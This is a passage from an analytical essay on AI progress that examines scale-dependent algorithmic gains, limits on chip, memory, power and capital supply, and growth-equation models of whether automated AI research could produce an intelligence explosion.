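Josephson guesses that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, nearly all of it from the Transformer and its derivatives, and infers that AI systems would need a lot of compute to find the next ones. The inference is weaker than the guess, because the Transformer, the most valuable innovation of the past decade, took little compute to discover, even though it was worth far more in large models. Sanderson and colleagues estimate its gain at 20- to 50-fold, a figure they take from the original 2017 paper,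 in which a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations matched an older translation system that had needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹. An H100 could train that Transformer in about an hour. Sanderson and colleagues also note that their categories describe the scale at which an innovation helps most, which may be far from the scale at which someone first notices it.

Tom Davidson made the related objection to Josephson's argument that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though very few experiments are as large as a frontier training run. Josephson answers that even a "small" experiment at the leading laboratories may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a fair point about cost, but in making it he concedes that researchers can identify important innovations without running every test at full size.

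The opposite problem, which came up in Alex Paino's work on GPT-4.5, is that some ideas work in a small model but disappoint in a large one. Wen, Hall, Ma and colleagues measured this effect for optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). Researchers had claimed that newer optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as efficient as the standard one, AdamW. Once the team properly tuned all ten optimisers in the study, the best were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in a model with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient in one with 1.2 billion.

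Rankings can even reverse in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the successful ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that some methods that lead on small budgets fall behind on large ones, but that researchers can often predict this. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, performance P follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

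P = P₀ + (A − P₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

P₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. A method may improve quickly at first and still have a low ceiling. By fitting the curve to the early part of a run, researchers can estimate the ceiling without completing the run. This supports Davidson's objection, although establishing the curve-fitting approach took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which few university groups could afford.

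### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

The standard estimate of software progress implies that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The strongest evidence on how much new algorithms help comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations responsible for this gain.

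They began with ablations. In an ablation, a researcher takes a modern model, replaces one component with an older version and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same error. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the gains were modest:

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
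| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

The gains also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once to recreate an early Transformer, they measured a combined gain of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 implied by testing each change separately. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the Model T did. Researchers design a model's parts to work together, so replacing one at a time makes each look more important than it was.

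Next they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the network most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time, while a Transformer can process a whole passage at once during training. At the small scale of these experiments, all the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a combined gain of 7.9 times. For some other innovations they had not tested, they took estimates from the literature: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Together these gains multiply to about 76, which is 290 times too small.

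Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. Reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction error that a better model could eliminate, fell as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTM, −0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and −0.093 for a modern one. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the exponent much more than six years of refinements to the Transformer did.

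Researchers also calculated that a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text matters more at larger scale. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase both at similar rates. For 1,000 times more compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times as much text, while the Chinchilla rule gives a model about 23 times larger trained on 44 times as much text.

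This is also the best example in the literature of a discovery that had to wait for compute. Barnett estimates that the Chinchilla experiments took about 10²³ operations, some 2,600 times as many as those in the Transformer paper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, suggests that nobody corrected Kaplan's rule sooner because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because exposing it required a series of expensive runs.

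Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all these results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a leading training run in 2023:

| Source of gain | Factor at 2023 compute | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | Yes |
| Everything else | 2.6 | No |
| All together | about 3,360 | |

The two scale-dependent changes multiply to about 1,309, or 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is equivalent to about a 2.1-fold increase each year and is smaller than the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Earlier versions of the paper gave larger figures because they extrapolated to 2025 compute. They put the total at more than 20,000, and *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gave the scale-dependent share as 91 percent. Many discussions still quote those numbers.

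### How a gain can grow without a new idea

An invented example shows why the exponents matter so much. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^−0.08 under an old method and as C^−0.10 under a new one. If a developer spends C with the old method and C′ with the new one, then

old loss = a × C^−0.08 and new loss = b × C′^−0.10,

where a and b are constants. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the new method needs to match the old:

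C′ = (b/a)¹⁰ × C^0.8.

The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

C/C′ = (a/b)¹⁰ × C^0.2.

Because 1,000^0.2 is about 4, the gain quadruples whenever the compute used with the old method rises 1,000-fold. If the new method is twice as efficient at 10²⁰ operations, it is about 8 times as efficient at 10²³ and about 32 times at 10²⁶, without any further improvement to the method. If the two exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would stay at 2.

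The growth rate of the gain depends slightly on which method's compute one counts, even though the two curves are the same. Measured against C′, the compute spent on the new method, the gain grows as C′^0.25, or 5.6-fold for every 1,000-fold increase. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain by the compute of the old method. With their measured exponents for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, it grows as C^0.28, or about 7-fold for every 1,000-fold increase.

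The gain from the Chinchilla correction follows a different formula. It is close to 1 at around 10²⁰ operations and grows roughly with the square root of compute above about 10²³. This growth is somewhat artificial, because it reflects how badly Kaplan's rule would perform at scales where no sensible developer would still follow it.

### The choice of reference algorithm

Scale-dependent gains make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose every laboratory switched to the new method in the example above, then made no further algorithmic changes while training compute grew 5-fold a year. Efficiency would improve by about 50 percent a year (5^0.25 ≈ 1.5) relative to the old method, but not at all relative to the new one.

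Gundlach and colleagues make this comparison with a series of growing mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year. Relative to dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every word, it stays at a factor of 2, so the yearly rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how far the field has moved beyond LSTMs. Estimating what researchers will add next year requires a comparison with the methods they use now.

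The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient at every scale, which is probably wrong. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) derived a scaling law that predicted a more than sevenfold efficiency gain at 10²² operations. To test it, the team trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each word, and it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion. A commenter in the discussion thread *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* says that estimates elsewhere are low partly because mixture-of-experts models need more text for each active parameter than many comparisons give them. If the advantage of these models grows with scale, progress relative to dense Transformers is above zero, and more of the total gain is scale-dependent than the 88 percent figure implies.

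Most estimates of yearly software progress ignore the possibility that some innovations make capability rise faster with compute. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, for example, all software progress adds the same amount of capability at every scale. They acknowledge that some innovations may depend on scale but leave this for later work. The yearly rates may still fairly describe what happened while compute was growing, but they are a poor guide to what would have happened without that growth.

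Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the paper to compare algorithmic progress under growing and constant compute. With the actual growth in compute, algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, doubling in efficiency every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ operations, they became only about 155 times more efficient, doubling every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithmic efficiency may have grown only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law.

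### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped below about 10¹⁷ operations, but the headline result extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²². Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls a similar extrapolation, over five orders of magnitude, "heroic". A power law that fits small models well may bend at larger scales, and small errors in its slope grow into large ones over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two slopes 25 percent narrower or wider, holding the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860.

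The exact figure of 3,360 is therefore not very reliable. The broader finding is more reliable, because the same two changes supply most of the measured gain in all of these variations. The slope for the Transformer also agrees with independent work that used similar data. The slope for the LSTM is less certain, because thousands of researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very few have tried to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer one, but they accept that better settings could narrow the gap. In that case, the Transformer's advantage would grow more slowly than they estimate.

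They also did not test the effect of data. Their factor of 3 for better datasets comes from other papers, while Patel and Han measured a factor of 12 between the web text of 2019 and that of 2025. The two studies cover different years and measure performance differently, so 12 cannot simply replace 3, but better data could plausibly fill the remaining gap of 6.5. Nobody knows whether gains from data grow or shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering out low-quality text helps small training runs and hurts very large ones. Data may also affect the slope itself. The Chinchilla team, using different text and a different way of splitting it, found an exponent of 0.154 for Transformers. The difference between that and 0.093 is larger than the difference between Transformers and LSTMs.

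Post-training is an even larger omission, since it has produced much of the recent progress. There is good reason to expect scale to matter there, because a model learns from reinforcement only when it sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts learns almost nothing from it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a large mixture-of-experts model that matched and then overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The larger model had presumably used more compute in pre-training, which would explain part of its apparent efficiency in post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale to some extent, but knows of no conclusive measurement.

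The recent year is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because AI kept improving without much growth in training compute. If software gains came mainly from applying scale-dependent innovations at larger scale, progress should have slowed markedly. Better data and the spread of reinforcement learning may explain why it did not. The theory could still be right about 2012 to 2023, when compute grew enormously, but the recent year shows that software can improve substantially by other means, at least for a while.

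MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) reports an analysis of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025. It found that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, while shared algorithmic progress and each company's own techniques matter more elsewhere. But this kind of analysis has trouble separating the effects of scale and algorithms. If an innovation helps only large models, its benefit appears where compute is high, and the analysis may credit it to compute. The result therefore fits the view that algorithmic gains depend on scale, but offers little independent support for it.

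### If compute stopped growing

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because existing innovations would stop becoming more valuable and researchers would have more trouble recognising new ones whose benefits appear only at larger scales. The first effect follows mathematically to the extent that past gains depended on scale. The second is less certain, given how little compute researchers needed to discover the Transformer.

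Readers of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* have drawn opposite lessons from it about a software intelligence explosion. One commenter takes the result as strong evidence that such an explosion is unlikely or would be slow, since nearly all past gains needed growing hardware. Another replies that if two changes produced 91 percent of the progress, nobody can say what a third would do. Forethought gives a fuller version of the second view. Each level of compute may make a new set of algorithms worthwhile, so we may not be able to judge from researchers' experience at 10¹⁸ operations how many remain to be found at 10²⁷. There might be far more to discover in an explosion that began at 10³² operations. This is possible, but it is an argument from ignorance about algorithms nobody has seen, and the limited evidence from the past points to slower progress at fixed compute.

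The pattern also suggests that software progress is not naturally smooth, since it consists of two large changes five years apart with many small refinements around them. Developers kept building larger machines, which spread the benefits of the large changes over years and made improvement appear continuous. In the earlier version of the paper, for example, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, 28 times at 10¹⁷ and 91 times at the scale of its first use in 2017. On the current figures, its advantage had reached 352 times by 2023.

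Forethought points out that an innovation worth a factor of 3 today might be worth a factor of 100 at some future scale. If someone makes the next discovery of this kind after machines of that scale already exist, its full benefit could arrive at once. But an advantage that large is unlikely to go unnoticed for long while compute keeps growing. If nobody had invented the Transformer by now, even a clumsy version would beat an LSTM by so much that any laboratory trying it would notice.

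## What limits hardware growth, and how software speeds it up

If software progress depends on growing compute, it matters how long compute can keep growing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but that year was unusual because companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Nvidia had the new H100 to sell. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

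Those figures describe new chips, but the total stock has grown at a similar rate, about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. An agent on a long task repeatedly consults a large store of text and earlier results, so its speed depends heavily on a chip's memory and links to other chips. Epoch AI's index of this capacity covers arithmetic, memory and communication, and newer chips have improved most in the last two. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. The growth in agent capacity may matter more for takeoff than the growth in total stock, because it determines how many more copies of an AI researcher could work at once.

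### Performance, output and spending

The growth in compute can be divided in two ways:

compute sold = number of chips × performance per chip
compute sold = money spent × performance per dollar.

The second is easier to measure. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, in constant dollars, add up to about $120 billion of spending on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, a rise of 63 percent. The average dollar also bought 91 percent more performance in 2025, so the total performance bought rose about 3.1-fold (1.63 × 1.91).

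That gain in performance per dollar was far above the average of 49 percent a year, because improvement is uneven. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose only about 6 percent a year. Then Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, and their share of spending rose from a fifth in the last quarter of 2024 to three-fifths two quarters later. If spending grows 70 percent a year, as the largest cloud companies' investment has, and performance per dollar grows at its average rate, compute sold grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the October estimate.

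Google's TPU chips illustrate the first equation. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 21 percent more powerful. Over longer periods, performance per chip matters much more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and performs roughly 200 times as well.

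### Packaging, memory and factories

An AI chip combines parts from very few suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced logic, the circuits that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to those circuits quickly. TSMC then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic.

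Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC raised its packaging capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to nearly 40,000 at the end of 2024 and about 70,000 at the end of 2025. (A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.) TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that the shortfall would narrow from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year.

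By then memory had become the main problem. Newer chips need much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

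Advanced logic has been easier to obtain because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and computers. This works only while other buyers still have capacity to give up. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year and total output stayed flat, its share would rise from 12 to 96 percent in three years. Long before that, chipmakers would need more factories, which take years to build and equip. AI companies may already be reaching this limit. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported shortages in March 2026 of wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses.

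Hardware takes time to build and install, even with spare capacity at every stage. TSMC makes a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. In early 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave needed another three months to install new hardware, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

### Electricity and capital

The International Energy Agency projects in its November 2026 outlook that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice what they use now (reported in Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That is an average of about 114 gigawatts for all data centres, including those that do no AI work.

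If AI's power use kept growing at its past rate, it would soon exceed the agency's projection. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs doubled every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. Even from 20 gigawatts, four annual doublings would bring the total to 320, nearly three times the projection for all data centres. Chips are becoming more efficient, but the two doubling rates imply that performance per watt improves by only about 26 percent a year. So either the growth of AI's power use will slow sharply or the projection is much too low.

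According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the outlook lists delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment, which are reasons to expect a slowdown. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them.

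Money is the other limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. In June, Epoch AI also projected that by the third quarter, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would be investing more than the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to cover the difference.

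The leading AI developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and both grow at OpenAI's rate while the world's stock keeps tripling, their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

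After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. If performance per dollar rises 49 percent a year, sustaining 4-fold annual growth would require investment to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Even without that speedup, it does not expect progress to stop, because constant spending still adds chips every year and developers can keep improving models on the compute they have.

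### Faster code and better chip designs

Software can relieve some of these limits. The quickest way is to improve the low-level code that tells chips how to carry out a calculation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is a small early example. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are changed further. AlphaEvolve made one piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut their total training time by 1 percent. Judging from these two figures, this code had taken up only about 5 percent of the training time.

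A 1 percent cut in training time is worth about as much as 1 percent more chips, and it arrives much sooner. Google said that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise training code from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. At the end of 2025, Google owned AI chips equivalent to roughly five million H100s. If the same percentage applied to those chips, the gain would equal about 35,000 H100s.

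If an AI system cut training time by another 1 percent every week, training would become about 1.7 times faster in a year. But the chips' theoretical speed limits this kind of gain. If a training run uses 40 percent of that speed, perfect low-level code could make it at most 2.5 times faster. Any further speedup would require changing the calculation or the chip.

AI also helps design chips. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google removed them in a forthcoming TPU. An older system, AlphaChip, has arranged components on several generations of TPUs. It takes hours to do a job that took engineers weeks or months, although outside researchers dispute how much it improves on commercial design tools. Shortening one design step has a limited effect, because engineers still have to verify the whole chip, and manufacturers have to make enough copies to replace or add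 to millions of older chips.

The delays differ enormously between the ways of getting more from hardware:

| Change | Rough delay | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faster low-level code | Days to weeks | More work from installed chips |
| Renting chips that others were using | Weeks to months | More compute for one developer, none for the world |
| More packaging or memory production | One to three years | More chips |
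| New chip design | Years | More performance per chip |
| New factory | Years | A higher limit on chip production |

### How revenue becomes hardware

Revenue from better software also pays for more hardware. Anthropic is the clearest case. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for models that write code and carry out long tasks. Its spending on compute was $433 million in all of 2023. That spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI estimates that it reached nearly $10 billion in the third.

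Anthropic turned money into compute within months by renting chips that already existed. In one deal, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. This gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the world's supply. Strong demand also raises prices. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year.

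Revenue adds to the world's hardware more slowly, by funding the high prices and advance payments that persuade suppliers to expand. Meanwhile, the shortage limits revenue. Chiam and colleagues argue that Anthropic would have grown even faster in February 2026 with more compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that scarcity will raise the price of the best models and push developers towards more efficient ways of running them. Both support the co-scaling argument that software has to wait for hardware, at least when a company wants to sell access to it to millions of people. A laboratory that used its best model only for its own research would need far fewer chips.

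### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves AI software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, so each factory produces more computing power. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, equipment and power supply.

A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop. Forethought calls one that combines software with chip technology an "AI-technology intelligence explosion", and one that also includes production a "full-stack intelligence explosion". A software-only explosion could start fastest because software has the shortest delays. The other two would begin more gradually but could eventually become very fast, and they could still happen if software gains soon ran out. Forethought very roughly estimates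 that effective compute might rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

A related Forethought piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate*, estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These judgements assume that AI has already taken over the work, so they are not forecasts for the next few years.

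The slowest loop gets the highest probability. This makes sense because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, while a second factory is usually no harder to build than the first. If machines could do all the work of production, twice as many machines could build about twice as many new ones. That alone would produce steady exponential growth, and any further improvement in the machines would make growth accelerate. Shortages of land, energy or raw materials would limit growth at some point.

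The loops also differ in who gains. A software explosion could happen inside one company's data centres, so Forethought expects it to concentrate power in that company or its country. Improving chip technology requires cooperation between chip designers, TSMC, memory makers and equipment suppliers across several countries. A full-stack explosion would involve many more industries and favour countries that can build factories and power stations quickly. Suppliers already take a large part of the gains from AI. By May 2026, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had become the three most valuable companies in Asia, excluding state-owned firms.

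### How much a compute slowdown would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how AI capabilities would change if compute growth slowed. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model has a 50 percent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

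In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute (training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A), and researchers raise A by spending research compute E on experiments. The rate of improvement depends on two constants: λ, which measures how much extra experiments help, and β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When E grows steadily, A settles into a steady growth rate too:

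growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If training and research compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon for each 1 percent rise in effective compute. Everything in front of the growth of compute is constant, so halving that growth also halves the growth of the time horizon. Slower compute growth hurts twice, because it holds back both the training runs and the experiments that make them more efficient.

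Whitfill and colleagues assumed γ was constant because time horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within one family, as Ho and colleagues had done, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They call this consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems right for evidence from two model families.

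The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute growth will slow around 2028. With that slowdown, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend suggests. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

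Harder milestones are delayed more because they fall further into the slow period. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone expected in mid-2029 under the old trend would then come six months late, and one expected at the end of 2032 would come four years late.

The main weakness is the assumption that compute alone limits algorithmic research. As Whitfill and colleagues point out, this rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their result cannot count as evidence against one. They also tried including human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But 1.6-fold growth in human staff is far smaller than the growth a laboratory could get by running thousands of AI researchers.

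METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, was less pessimistic. It predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this, and that AI would begin to automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

The slowdown has not yet reached the leading laboratories. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. In November, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic. Capabilities have also kept up with the old trend. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and doubling every 218 days would bring that to between six and seven hours by December 2026. Leading models now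 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The largest training runs grew only modestly over the year to early 2026, yet AI kept improving. This is consistent with the model, because its input is all the compute used for research and training, and a developer can expand its experiments without training a much larger model. Whitfill and colleagues would predict steady progress while compute grows fast, and so would most of their critics. Their predictions will differ only when compute growth slows, which would be in about two years according to OpenAI's projections.

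## Whether software gains compound or fade

Whitfill and colleagues assumed in their forecast that algorithms improve only as fast as research compute grows. If AI systems instead take over the research while the stock of chips stays fixed, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software further. But these researchers also use up the easy ideas, so each improvement takes more work than the last. An equation from growth economics shows when the first effect outweighs the second.

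### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technology in general, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In one common notation, it is

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × L^λ.

A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute for the same result. L is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

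The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If φ is 0, a team of constant size adds the same amount to A every year. If φ is 1, the team raises A by the same percentage every year. If φ is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help, but not enough to keep percentage growth from slowing. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

The exponent λ describes how much progress is lost when researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 41 percent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

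When φ is below 1, a field can keep up a steady rate of progress only by adding researchers. If labour grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too:

growth of A = λ/(1 − φ) × growth of L.

The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Whitfill and colleagues used the same ratio, written λ/β, with research compute in place of labour.

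### When the researchers are software

If the number of chips is fixed and software becomes twice as efficient to run, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then proportional to efficiency, so L = cA for some constant c. Putting this into the growth equation gives

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(φ+λ).

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(φ+λ−1).

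If φ + λ is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, progress slows down, though it never quite stops. The condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as λ > 1 − φ, and when φ is below 1, dividing by 1 − φ turns it into r > 1. (If φ were 1 or more, even a fixed number of researchers would produce exponential or faster growth.)

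The assumption that labour is proportional to efficiency is a simplification. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that it describes ever more researchers of the same ability, an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. The result may therefore be a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But the assumption requires models that need less compute to run, while most estimates of software progress measure reductions in the compute needed to train them. The equation also leaves out research compute, and a shortage of it may hold back even a huge number of researchers.

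### Three cases

Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(φ+λ−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 11 months | 84 months | no limit |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | 45 months | 90 months |
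| 1.0 | 2.0 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

The totals in the last column are finite where the time per doubling shrinks by a constant factor. With λ = 0.6, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so the whole series takes 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 times as long as the first doubling. With λ = 1, it takes about 3.4 times as long as the first doubling.

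An r above 1 therefore does not by itself mean fast progress. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. They would take 60 months at a constant six months each, and would still take 45 months with r = 1.2. Acceleration and slowdown also look similar at first. The first three doublings take 17 months with r = 1.2 and 19 months with r = 0.8, and no existing measure of software progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

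Progress can be fast even when r is below 1, because the pace also depends on the initial amount of labour. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. If labour suddenly rose 1,000-fold and λ were 0.4, software would at first improve about 16 times as fast. With r = 0.8, each doubling would then take 7 percent longer than the last, but the pace would take 40 doublings to fall back to its old level. Software would probably reach some ceiling long before that. So even a feedback loop that fades could bring years of progress in a few months, if the extra researchers had enough compute to test their ideas.

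### The time each round takes

Taken literally, a finite total time for all doublings means that software becomes infinitely efficient on a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects this. The equation must stop describing reality by that date.

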